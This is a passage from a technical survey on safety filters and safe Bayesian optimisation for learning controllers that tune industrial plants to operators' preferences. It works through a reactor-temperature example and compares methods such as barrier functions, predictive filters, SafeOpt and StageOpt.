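4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 keeps the plant in S, and therefore within its limits, at every later step.

The preference model appears only in step 2, where it chooses between actions that all satisfy step 3. A badly wrong preference model could waste energy or annoy the operator, but it could not take the plant out of S. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) uses this kind of step-by-step proof for learning controllers in general. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that the proof holds for any sequence of policies from any learning algorithm, so it also covers an optimiser that keeps adapting while the plant runs.

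In the example reactor, S contains all temperatures up to 140 °C. With the worst disturbance of 1 °C, an action u is in A(T) if T + 0.5u + 1 ≤ 140, which means

u ≤ 2(139 − T).

At 136 °C, the filter allows u up to 6. At 140 °C, it requires u to be −2 or lower. Full cooling is −10, so enough cooling is available even at the limit, and A(T) is never empty.

This check also catches the unsafe combination of operator B's 137 °C target with operator A's gentle pace. Without the filter, five bad disturbances in a row take the reactor to 140.05 °C under that policy. After four of them, the reactor is at 139.73 °C and the policy proposes u = −1.37. The filter lowers this to −1.47, so the fifth disturbance takes the temperature to exactly 140 °C.

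### What the proof assumes

The model has to cover everything the real plant can do. It can be much simpler than the plant if its disturbance bound is wide enough to account for the difference. It also has to cover what the plant does between checks, because a hard limit applies at every moment and the filter acts only once per step. A model that was correct at commissioning can become invalid when a heat exchanger fouls or someone replaces a heater.

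The filter also needs correct measurements, or at least a correct bound on their error. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.5 °C, the filter has to allow for the reactor being that much hotter than the reading, which lowers the cap at a reading of 136 °C from 6 to 5. An error that the filter doesn't allow for is more dangerous. If the thermometer reads 136 °C when the reactor is at 139 °C, u = 6 could take the reactor to 143 °C.

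A(x) must never be empty, but it can be even when every limit is sensible on its own. Suppose operator A asks the optimiser to keep the reactor between 129.5 and 130.5 °C. No action can guarantee that, because disturbances alone spread the next temperature over 2 °C. The software must therefore be able to drop an operator's range and notify the operator, while keeping the 140 °C limit. If the hard limits themselves leave no permitted action, as can happen in real plants, a fallback controller has to take over.

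Finally, the part of the software that learns from operators must not be able to change the limits, the model or the disturbance bound. The bound is the easiest to overlook. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that learn it from data to make filters less cautious. In the example, a month of small disturbances might reduce the estimated bound from 1 °C to 0.5 °C. The cap at 136 °C would then rise from 6 to 7, even though the 140 °C limit had not changed. Engineers should approve such a change as they would a change to the limit itself. They also have to make sure nothing can bypass the filter, such as a second program that writes setpoints directly.

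### Masks, projection and shields

An action mask suits equipment with a short list of settings. At each step, the software checks every setting, gives the unsafe ones a probability of zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the reactor's control had only the settings −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, the mask at 136 °C would remove 10 and leave the other four. The controller never proposes an unsafe action, so nothing needs correcting afterwards. However, the number of checks grows with the number of actions, and ten machines with three settings each have 59,049 combinations.

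For continuous controls, a filter can use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

minimise ‖u′ − u‖² over all u′ in A(x),

where u is the proposed action and u′ the one carried out. With a single control, this only means cutting u back to the cap, so a proposal of 9 at 136 °C becomes 6. With several controls, the software has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and "nearest" depends on the units. One degree of coolant temperature and one kilogram per second of feed are not comparable until somebody scales them. That scaling can reflect the operator's preferences, because every candidate in A(x) is safe.

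*Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) uses both methods in an industrial microgrid, a local power network that supplies a steelmaking line and its energy storage. Masks rule out production steps that would break the process sequence, interrupt a step that has to finish or use equipment that is still occupied. Projection keeps power commands within a range that depends partly on how much energy is in storage.

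*STEMS* (2025) applies projection to building energy systems, where one constraint keeps a battery's charge within safe bounds. It carries out a proposed action unchanged if the action passes every check, and otherwise solves for the closest safe action. Projection works only if the optimisation problem has a solution. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors can make such problems unsolvable even when a safe action exists. They recommend keeping the previous solution or a failsafe controller ready for that case.

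A shield in the strict sense is built from a formal model. Engineers write rules about sequences of events, such as "never open the feed valve unless the agitator has been running for a minute", in a logical language. Software combines the rules with a simplified model of the plant to map all possible states, and works out in advance which actions could ever lead to a broken rule. The guarantee covers complicated sequences that a bound on one variable cannot express. But the preparation grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, according to Krasowski and colleagues, so the method is limited to small models. It suits start-up sequences and interlocks better than continuously varying quantities such as reactor temperature.

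### Barrier functions

The one-step check lets the reactor use up its whole distance to the limit in a single step. A barrier function restricts how quickly the plant may approach the limit. It is a function h that is zero or positive on S and negative outside it. In discrete time, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as especially natural for controllers that work in steps, the filter allows an action only if

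h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state),

where α is between 0 and 1. For a plant whose state changes continuously at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the corresponding condition is ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, where α is now an increasing function that is zero at zero. In both versions, if h starts at or above zero, it stays there.

For the reactor, h(T) = 140 − T is the remaining distance to the limit. With α = 1/2, each step may use at most half of it, even under the worst disturbance:

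140 − (T + 0.5u + 1) ≥ (140 − T)/2, so u ≤ 138 − T.

Setting α = 1 gives the one-step check again.

| Temperature | Highest u, one-step check | Highest u, half-distance barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 130 °C | 10 (full heating) | 8 |
| 136 °C | 6 | 2 |
| 138 °C | 2 | 0 |
| 140 °C | −2 | −2 |

From 136 °C, the one-step check allows a rise to 140 °C in the worst case, and the barrier allows a rise to 138 °C. Both keep this reactor within its limit, so the choice between them is partly a matter of preference. If the controller's proposed heating always exceeds what the filter allows, the one-step check holds the reactor at 139 °C on average, with changes in u of up to 4 per step. The barrier holds it at 138 °C, with changes of up to 2. If each extra degree earns $20 an hour, using the barrier costs $20 an hour. An operator could be allowed to choose α from a set of values, as long as the filter has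 been proved valid for all of them.

Suppose that disturbances can reach 3 °C, but both filters still assume a maximum of 1 °C. From 136 °C, the one-step check's u = 6 can take the reactor to 142 °C. The barrier's u = 2 takes it to 140 °C at most, but from there both filters allow u = −2, and another 3 °C disturbance takes it to 142 °C. If disturbances of this size continue, the one-step check holds the temperature at 142 °C, while the barrier lets it rise towards 144 °C. Although the barrier is more cautious below the limit, it is less strict above it because it only requires the reactor to recover half of the excess at each step. A simple remedy is to apply full cooling whenever the temperature is above 140 °C.

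The reactor has enough cooling for these larger disturbances. With the correct bound of 3 °C, the one-step check would allow u up to 2 at 136 °C and require −6 or lower at 140 °C, which is well within the available range. Full cooling would be too weak only for disturbances above 5 °C, and then no filter could guarantee the limit. If the temperature after a step shows that the model, its bound or the thermometer is wrong, the software should alert engineers and switch to a wider bound prepared in advance. The limit may already have been broken by then, which is one reason for the 10 °C margin to the trip.

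*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that using a barrier function is easier than finding a valid one for a plant whose controls have limited strength. For example, suppose the reactor's coolant valve is slow, so u can change by at most 4 per step. At 130 °C, the barrier allows u = 8, which may take the reactor to 135 °C. There the barrier requires u to be 3 or lower, but the valve can only bring it down to 4. A(x) is then empty, so the function that worked for the original reactor is not a valid barrier for this one.

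Software can also learn a barrier from data. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn both the barrier and a model of the system. This gives a bound on the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a finite time. For a hard limit, that guarantee is weaker than one from a proven barrier with a known disturbance bound.

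### Predictive filters and a known way back

The one-step check also fails for the slow valve because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes, an action can violate no limit now and still lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. A predictive filter therefore accepts an action only if it can find a series of backup actions to follow it that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a terminal set, a region where a simple known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

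For the reactor with the slow valve, the backup is to increase cooling as fast as the valve allows. The terminal set consists of temperatures up to 140 °C with u at −2 or lower. If u stays in that range, the temperature cannot rise even under the worst disturbance. The table shows what happens starting from 136 °C if the previous setting was u = 4 and every disturbance is the worst possible.

| Proposed u | Temperature after each step, with the backup from step 2 | Result |
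|---|---|---|
| 6 | 140, 142, 142, 140 °C | Rejected |
| 4 | 139, 140, 139, 136 °C | Accepted |
| 2 | 138, 138, 136, 132 °C | Accepted |

The one-step check would have allowed u = 6, because the first temperature in that row is within the limit.

The backup plan also solves the problem of having no permitted actions. Each time the filter accepts an action, it stores the rest of the backup plan. If it finds no acceptable action at the next step, it follows the stored plan until it finds one or the plant reaches the terminal set. If the disturbance bound is valid and the filter plans for the worst disturbance, there is always a permitted action. The filter has to compute a prediction, and often solve a full optimisation, at every step. It also needs a terminal set that engineers have proved safe. A reactor keeps reacting and can't simply stop as a car can, so its backup plan has to end in a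 state such as strong cooling with the feed closed.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares when three designs that rely on such a backup leave the main controller alone. This matters for preferences because they can affect the plant only where the filter doesn't intervene. A weak backup makes the filter intervene earlier, leaving less room for preferences. Improving the emergency cooling could therefore give operators more choice in normal operation.

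Some systems simulate the effect of an action without checking that the system can return to a safe state afterwards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each proposed switching action one step ahead and rejects it if any power line would carry more than its rated load. This catches immediate overloads but does not establish that the grid can avoid later ones. A longer simulation reduces this risk but does not remove it, as Alhazmi's six-hour check still missed a series of moves that destabilised a vessel.

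*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "safety layer" for a neural network that helps adjust a controller's actions, rather than for a filter. The controller runs a simulated polymerisation reactor. The network predicts how far temperature and polymer concentration will be from their setpoints, and the software shifts each action in the direction that reduces this error. On a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best runs in the training data, the correction raised a weak controller's average score from 39.5 to 71.3. It made almost no difference to a strong controller's average (92.0 and 92.3), although the score of that controller's worst start-up run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

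These results are good for control quality, but nothing in the correction blocks an action that would take the reactor to about 365 K, where it can run away. The correction also made the weak controller more aggressive, with some overshoot. A plant that uses this kind of correction layer still needs a filter after it.

### How a filter affects learning

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not make the controller worse at its job, even though it prevents the controller from exploring freely. A policy trained behind the filter can achieve as much long-run reward as the best policy that never violates a limit, provided that it keeps running behind the same filter. The theorem requires a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if the action could take the plant out of the largest possible safe set. It also requires that every training run starts in that set, and that the plant and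 the reward do not change over time.

The same filter works with any number of policies, as long as the plant and its limits stay the same. This avoids a weakness of constrained reinforcement learning, where a change in the learned reward can make the multiplier wrong. When operator B takes over from operator A, the optimiser can switch to B's policy without changing the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs for each method. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a backup plan, and accepted the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. This filter allowed no violations during training. Another filter, which used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. With either filter, the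 final policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

A large plant is unlikely to have a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and Bloor and colleagues note that a distillation column may have hundreds. Engineers then have to choose between a smaller set that they can prove is safe and a larger one that they can only estimate. Using the smaller set reduces production somewhat, but only it preserves the proof needed for a hard limit.

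A controller trained behind a filter may not learn to propose safe actions itself. At 136 °C, the one-step check turns proposals of 7 and 10 into the same action, u = 6, with the same result and reward. The reward therefore doesn't favour 7 over 10, or train the controller to propose 6 itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and shows that it can leave a policy proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, even when the best action is well inside the safe set.

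The plant then tends to operate at the boundary of what the filter allows. Suppose again that the reward learned for operator B wrongly peaks at 141 °C. The brisk policy proposes too much heat at every step, the filter cuts it back every time, and the reactor runs between 138 and 140 °C. B would prefer 137 °C, but the mistake may go unnoticed because the reactor never violates the limit. The reactor also has no margin left for a disturbance larger than the assumed one. Engineers should therefore track how often the filter intervenes. Interventions at nearly every step suggest that the preference model or the policy is wrong.

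A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action:

reward − w‖u − u′‖².

With w = 1, a proposal of 10 at 136 °C loses 16 points, a proposal of 7 loses 1, and a proposal of 6 loses none. This gives the controller an incentive to stay within the cap. The method resembles the fixed penalties of constrained reinforcement learning, but here a badly chosen w can only reduce performance, because the filter still blocks any action over the cap.

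Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of training controllers behind a filter on a simulated pendulum and drone, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. None of the filtered controllers violated a limit. On the drone, adding a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Markgraf and colleagues tested four tasks, including an energy system that had to keep a building near its target temperature at low electricity cost. Penalties helped in most cases, but a large one could make the pendulum controller considerably worse.

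Markgraf and colleagues also tried building the filter into the policy, so that the learning algorithm could calculate how the filter changes each action. Without corrections, training often failed to converge for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. With corrections, the results matched or beat those of the simpler approach, which treats the filter as part of the plant and adds a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. For most plants, it seems reasonable to start with the simpler approach.

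Engineers could also train the policy without the filter and add the filter afterwards, as the power-grid system does. The safety proof still holds, but Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such policies kept triggering the filter, which made the controlled system oscillate. An operator who dislikes frequent moves would object to the oscillation, even though the optimiser had learned to keep the plant steady. When operators compare runs, the preference model should learn from the actions that the filter let through, since those are what the operators saw.

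### Learning only the parameters of a recipe

Engineers can restrict what the software may learn, rather than check every action. Many batch plants follow an operating recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "raise the feed at this rate until the vessel holds this much". In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept such a recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor and let reinforcement learning choose only its 14 parameters. These include the slopes of the feed ramps, the temperature setpoints, the settings of a PID controller and the conditions for moving to the next phase. The software chooses each parameter when the recipe reaches it, based on the current state of the reactor, and ordinary PID controllers handle the rest of the control.

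Brandner and Lucia trained three recipe controllers, to make more product, shorten batches, or do both. All three were more than an hour faster per batch on average than a manually tuned recipe, and none violated a limit in 50 test batches. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 controllers to set the feed and cooling directly, and these did much worse. Only 58 of them finished all 50 batches within five hours each, and the best of those 58 violated limits in 1.54% of the states it passed through.

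Optimising a recipe seems well suited to learning from operators. An operator can read a recipe and discuss it with an engineer, which is hardly possible with a neural network that adjusts valves directly. A preference for a slower feed ramp or a cooler second phase also corresponds to a parameter the optimiser can change.

The safety of Brandner and Lucia's method depends on a range of parameters certified by experts, rather than on a filter. They argue that recipes and PID controllers designed by experts should be safe within that range. Training penalised violations heavily but did not rule them out. If every combination of parameters in the range is safe, the separation argument applies, with parameters in place of actions. The tests cannot replace the certification, because 50 batches without a violation are consistent with violations in up to about 6% of batches, at 95% confidence.

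Certifying each parameter separately is not enough either, because values that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, as B's target and A's pace are. For the example reactor, engineers would have to certify the rule T* ≤ 140 − 1/k rather than separate ranges for T* and k. Such interactions are harder to find in a recipe with 14 parameters, so a filter on the individual actions is a sensible second safeguard.

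### When a person carries out the action

If the optimiser only recommends actions, filtering its recommendations does not guarantee that the plant stays within its limits. The proof requires that every action carried out comes from A(x), but the operator may enter a different value from the one recommended, or enter the recommended one late or only in part.

A safe recommendation can become unsafe just because the operator enters it late. Suppose the reactor is at 136 °C with u = 0, and the optimiser recommends u = 6. If the operator enters it two steps later, disturbances may have raised the temperature to 138 °C, and u = 6 could then take it to 142 °C. To remain safe for two steps, the recommendation can be no higher than u = 2, the cap at 138 °C. Each recommendation should therefore have an expiry time, and the software should withdraw it earlier if the plant leaves the conditions for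 which it was checked.

When the optimiser recommends several moves together, such as more feed and more cooling, the filter may have approved only the combination. An operator who enters the new feed rate and is then interrupted leaves the reactor with more feed and the old cooling. The software should check the expected state after each move and list the moves in a safe order, which here probably means cooling first.

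A stronger solution is to place the filter after the person, where it checks each setpoint as the operator enters it. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) describes predictive filters that can take commands from a human or a learning controller, and demonstrates the method on a driver assistance system. The same proof covers both sources because it does not depend on where a command comes from. However, placing the filter here lets software refuse an operator's command, so a wrong model or a faulty sensor could block an action that the plant needs.

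## Trying out new settings when the safe range is not fully known

A safety filter can enforce a limit only if engineers know how each action affects the limited quantity, and sometimes they don't. Suppose the example reactor feeds a vessel whose pressure must stay below 10 bar, and nobody knows how this pressure depends on the reactor's target temperature. At 130 °C, where the reactor has run for years, the pressure is 8 bar. Operator B would like to try 137 °C. A simulator cannot show whether that is safe, because engineers would need to know this relationship to build one. Somebody has to run the reactor at higher temperatures and measure the pressure without letting it reach 10 bar.

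Learning preferences makes this problem harder to avoid. If the simulator cannot be trusted, B can only compare runs that have actually happened, so every new setting offered for comparison is also a safety test. Here, a test is a run with one fixed setting, and its margin is the smallest distance to the limit during that run. At 130 °C the margin is 2 bar.

### Estimating a margin from a few tests

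A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. It gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, tested or not. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and a formula called the kernel defines how similar. In one common kernel, the correlation between the results at two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the function can change.

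Suppose that before any test the model's estimate of the margin is 0 bar at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 2 bar, and that ℓ is 5 °C. An exact measurement of 2 bar at 130 °C then changes the estimates at other temperatures. At a temperature where the margin has correlation ρ with the margin at 130 °C, the new estimate is 2ρ bar and the new standard deviation is 2√(1 − ρ²) bar.

| Target | Correlation with 130 °C | Estimated margin (bar) | Standard deviation (bar) | Lower bound (bar) |
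|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 °C | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 132 °C | 0.92 | 1.85 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 133 °C | 0.84 | 1.67 | 1.10 | −0.53 |
| 137 °C | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.85 | −2.96 |

The lower bound is the estimate minus two standard deviations. It is positive at 132 °C, so a cautious optimiser could test that temperature next. At 137 °C the estimate is positive, but it is so uncertain that the actual margin could easily be negative.

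### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which dates from 2015, uses such bounds to search for the best setting while testing only settings it can certify as safe. The original version defined safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to any number of separate limits. An operator's preferences can then determine performance without affecting what counts as safe. The procedure runs as follows:

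1. **Start from a known safe setting**, such as 130 °C.
2. **Run a test** and measure the performance and the margin to each limit.
3. **Update the bounds.** A Gaussian process for each quantity gives a lower and an upper bound at every setting. New data may narrow these bounds but never widen them, so the certified set cannot shrink.
4. **Certify new settings.** A setting a′ joins the certified set if, for every limit, some setting a that is already certified satisfies l(a) − L|a − a′| ≥ 0. Here l(a) is the lower bound on the margin at a, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the margin can change per unit of the setting.
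5. **List the settings worth testing.** Some certified settings might turn out to be the best. Others, called expanders, would allow SafeOpt to certify more settings if their margins proved as large as their upper bounds allow.
6. **Test the most uncertain setting on the list**, and return to step 3.

For example, if the lower bound on the safety margin at 130 °C is 1.8 bar and the margin can fall by at most 0.8 bar per degree, then the margin at 132 °C is at least 0.2 bar, and SafeOpt certifies that setting as safe. The most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the certified set at first, so the early search mostly expands the set. Whenever the search ends, SafeOpt recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

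Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the whole series of tests, no test breaks a limit and the recommended setting ends up within a chosen tolerance of the best one that SafeOpt can safely reach. That setting may not be the best safe one overall, because SafeOpt can only extend the certified set from settings already in it. If 137 °C were safe but 135 °C were not, for example, SafeOpt would never certify 137 °C.

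The proof sets the width of the bounds, in standard deviations, to

B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ describes the measurement noise and γ the most that the tests so far could have revealed. B limits how large and how irregular the unknown functions can be, relative to the kernel. These widths can be too cautious to be useful, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant 2 in their experiments. They note that this roughly limits the chance of failure in each test instead of in the whole series. The difference is large. If the model is right and a test lies exactly at the edge of the certified set, the chance of a violation is about 2.3%. For 30 such tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation is about 50%.

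In experiments on a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, SafeOpt tuned two controller gains over 30 test flights, starting from a stable controller that performed poorly. The search range included gains that would certainly have caused a crash, but SafeOpt tested no unsafe ones. It found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly to a new position.

SafeOpt can also account for conditions it does not control, which Berkenkamp and colleagues call contexts. For the reactor, feed composition would be one. A different feed could release more gas and raise the pressure at the same temperature, so a certificate for one feed does not automatically apply to another. The theory assumes that at least one setting is known to be safe in every context, and the software can prompt an expert for help when no safe setting is known. A change of operator does not affect the certificates,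 so tests made during A's shift can help certify settings for B.

### StageOpt and preference feedback

SafeOpt alternates between expanding the certified set and looking for the best setting. StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) presented in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, separates the two. In the first stage it tests only expanders, choosing the one with the most uncertain margin each time, until the uncertainty falls below a fixed tolerance. In the second stage it searches the certified set with an ordinary optimisation method.

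This two-stage approach makes it easy to use preferences. The first stage needs only measurements of the safety margins, so operators don't have to judge anything. The second stage can use comparisons instead of numerical scores, with a model such as Bradley-Terry to link them to utilities. An optimiser could complete the first stage once, then repeat the second for each operator.

Sui and colleagues prove two results, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ. The first stage breaks no limit and, after a finite number of tests, certifies every setting it could safely reach at the chosen tolerance. The second stage then finds a setting whose utility is within a chosen distance of the best of these settings. The second proof applies to numerical scores, so it does not guarantee that comparisons will find the best setting equally well. This limitation does not affect safety, because the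 second stage chooses only from certified settings, as an optimiser behind a filter does.

Sui and colleagues used the preference version of StageOpt to choose patterns of spinal cord stimulation to improve the grip of a patient with tetraplegia. Poor patterns can be painful and can set back rehabilitation. Over ten weeks and 564 trials with a 32-channel electrode, StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region, and after about 400, its patterns were clearly better than their own best choice.

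This is encouraging evidence from a setting where mistakes matter, but it comes from one patient and took many trials. A plant that could test one setting a day would need more than a year for 400 tests, and StageOpt assumes that the system does not change during that time.

SafeOpt and StageOpt may run many unnecessary tests. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) criticise them for exploring the entire safe region even when the best setting is already known to be safe. Their method, GoOSE, can be added to any optimiser. If the optimiser suggests a setting that GoOSE has certified as safe, the test goes ahead. Otherwise, GoOSE tests other certified settings that could show whether the suggestion is safe. If it still cannot certify the suggested setting, GoOSE removes that setting from the options and the optimiser suggests another.

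This seems to suit operator preferences better. Operator A likes 130 °C, so while A is on shift, nobody needs to know how the pressure behaves at 136 °C. Only B's preference gives a reason to approach the limit, and approaching it less often leaves fewer chances of being wrong about the model.

### What a user's safety label can certify

SafeOpt and StageOpt need a numerical value for each safety margin. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, instead ask users to compare runs and to label each one "safe" or "unsafe". Their algorithm, SA-LineCoSpar, fits a single utility to both kinds of answer and treats a setting as unsafe if its utility is below a threshold. To handle several parameters at once, it searches only the settings already tried and those on a random line through the best one so far.

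The algorithm avoids settings that users are likely to call unsafe, but it may still try an unsafe one. It can try any setting whose estimated utility, minus half a standard deviation, is above the threshold. If the model is right, a setting at the edge of this region has about a 69% chance of being safe, compared with about 98% for a bound of two standard deviations. Cosner and colleagues chose the looser bound because "unsafe" in their work means undesirable, not catastrophic, and they consider methods like SafeOpt too conservative for such cases.

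Researchers used SA-LineCoSpar to tune a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. The algorithm adjusted four parameters of the robot's existing safety filter, which was based on a barrier function. These parameters set how cautious the filter was about disturbances and measurement errors. With cautious values calculated from worst-case estimates, the robot was safe but made no progress towards its goal. After 90 runs in simulation, 21 in a laboratory and 9 outdoors, the user was satisfied with how the robot passed between the obstacles. The learning caused only minor safety violations.

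For a plant, this would mean letting preferences adjust the filter's allowance for error, which is incompatible with the safety argument for filters. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the requirements of a provably safe controller to improve performance.

The labels also have the same weakness as limits inferred from preferences, because they reflect only what people can observe. Using one utility for both preference and safety can even make the model overestimate safety. If B keeps preferring hotter runs, the utility of high temperatures rises, which raises their estimated chance of being safe even though the pressure is getting closer to 10 bar. Safety labels, like inferred limits, should therefore be used only to remove settings from a certified set.

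### Methods that accept violations while they learn

*C-GLISp* asks the user to make the usual GLISp comparison after each test and to report separately whether the run was feasible, meaning that it broke no limit, and whether it was satisfactory overall. The software uses the feasibility reports to estimate the probability that an untested setting is feasible, giving most weight to the nearest tested settings. It then adds a penalty for probable infeasibility to the formula that GLISp uses to choose the next test.

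A penalty discourages unsafe tests but does not prevent them, and the search begins with settings spread at random across the whole range. On one benchmark, about a third of the range was feasible and 13 of the 50 tests were random, so around nine of those 13 would be expected to break a limit. The final settings were more reliable. On the benchmark with the most complicated limits, 96 of the method's 100 searches ended with a feasible setting, compared with 66 for plain GLISp. However, its results were less optimal, with a typical score of −0.36 against −0.52 for GLISp, where lower is better and −0.58 is the best possible.

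CrashPBO, described in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, April 2026), needs even less information. The user can report a run as a crash, and the software then records it as worse than every run that did not crash. These extra comparisons lower the estimated utility of similar settings, so the search tends to avoid them. The test problems were artificial, and about half of all settings counted as crashes. When each new run was compared with the best so far, the share of tests that crashed fell from 30% to 11%, with slightly better final performance. When the software proposed two new runs at a time, the share fell only from 18% to 12%.

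Menn and colleagues also had three people tune a quadrotor's backflip, with 15 trials each. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip, which shows that the method can adapt to individual taste. Each person's trials included two or three crashes. A typical trial took 25 seconds without a crash and 75 seconds with one.

Such crashes are acceptable for a small drone, and Menn and colleagues limit the method to failures from which the system can recover. A simulator easily meets this condition because breaking a limit there wastes only computing time, but a setting found in a simulator still needs cautious testing on the real plant. The condition may also hold for a pilot rig built to withstand failures, or for a limit that protects only product quality if the plant can afford to discard a batch, but it does not hold for a limit on vessel pressure.

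### Guessing how smooth the plant is

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if its assumptions about smoothness are right, and users mostly have to guess these. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong Lipschitz constant can lead to unsafe tests.

Suppose, for example, the reactor's true margin falls by only 0.1 bar per degree from 130 to 133 °C. Above 133 °C, a by-product starts to evaporate and the margin falls by 0.8 bar per degree. It is then 0.9 bar at 134 °C, reaches zero just above 135 °C and is −0.7 bar at 136 °C. For simplicity, suppose the optimiser considers only whole degrees, always tests the highest certified target and gets a lower bound 0.2 bar below the true margin.

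| Assumed L (bar per °C) | Highest target certified after 130 °C | Later tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (too low) | 136 °C | 136 °C | Pressure reaches 10.7 bar |
| 0.8 (correct) | 132 °C | 132 and 134 °C | Search stops safely at 134 °C |
| 1.6 (too high) | 131 °C | 131, 132 and 133 °C | Search stops safely at 133 °C |

In the first row, the lower bound at 130 °C is 1.8 bar, and 1.8 − 0.3 × 6 = 0, so the rule certifies 136 °C. The first test after the start then breaks the limit. Checking the assumed 0.3 bar per degree against data would not have helped, because the margin falls by only 0.1 bar per degree between 130 and 133 °C. An engineer with tests from that range would have concluded that 0.3 was cautious, and the steeper fall is above 133 °C, where nobody has measured yet.

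Setting the value too low is also worse than setting it too high. Doubling the correct value loses one degree and adds one test, while a value that is too low puts the vessel over its limit.

Many practical versions of SafeOpt leave out the Lipschitz constant and certify a setting whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound is positive. They still rely on a guess about how quickly the function can change, but it is now made through the kernel's length scale. After one test, the model certified 132 °C with the earlier length scale of 5 °C, but would have certified 136 °C with a length scale of 13 °C. Fitting the length scale to the data during the search can make the confidence bounds unreliable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed it before their experiments began.

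The comparison by Menn and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. When SafeOpt had exactly the right kernel, it caused few crashes but performed no better than random search, because it explored so little. On standard test functions, where its settings were only reasonable guesses, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO, which offers no safety guarantee. SafeOpt also sometimes got stuck near its starting point.

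One response is to drop the assumption and accept some violations. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) argue that B is so hard to set in practice that SafeOpt has no formal guarantee for any particular choice of B. Their alternative, SAFE-BOCP, uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust a model's uncertainty according to its past errors. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of unsafe tests, such as 10%. The bounds widen after each violation and narrow after each safe test. If violations accumulate too quickly, the software tests only the settings known from the start to be safe.

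Suppose the user allows 10% of 50 tests to be unsafe, with the bounds starting at zero standard deviations and an update rate of 1. If the first test breaks the limit, the bounds widen to about 1.9 standard deviations. If the second test also breaks it, the software returns to the known safe settings for the next 15 tests.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the margin is measured exactly, the share of unsafe tests does not exceed the chosen value by the end of the search, however irregular the plant is. For noisy measurements, a second version gives the same guarantee with a chosen probability. This guarantee is more trustworthy than SafeOpt's because it does not depend on a guess about smoothness, but it is weaker. It can allow five unsafe tests out of 50, however serious they are, so, like the budgets in constrained reinforcement learning, it suits quality limits but not hard safety limits.

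Another approach keeps the smoothness assumption but states it in terms engineers can discuss. CoLSafe, which Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. It needs a Lipschitz constant but not B. Baumann and colleagues argue that the constant is more intuitive, which seems right for a plant, because a process engineer may be able to say how many bar one degree could add but is unlikely to know the norm of the pressure function.

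CoLSafe's main advantage is speed. In a simulated robot-arm experiment with 410 test runs, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose the last setting, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe's certified set also grew faster at first, but it stopped growing after about 60 runs, and SafeOpt eventually certified a larger region. This is partly because CoLSafe's allowance for error is always at least L times the radius within which it averages measurements. With L = 0.8 bar per degree and a radius of half a degree, the allowance is at least 0.4 bar. On a real arm, CoLSafe caused no failures and improved performance faster than SafeOpt.

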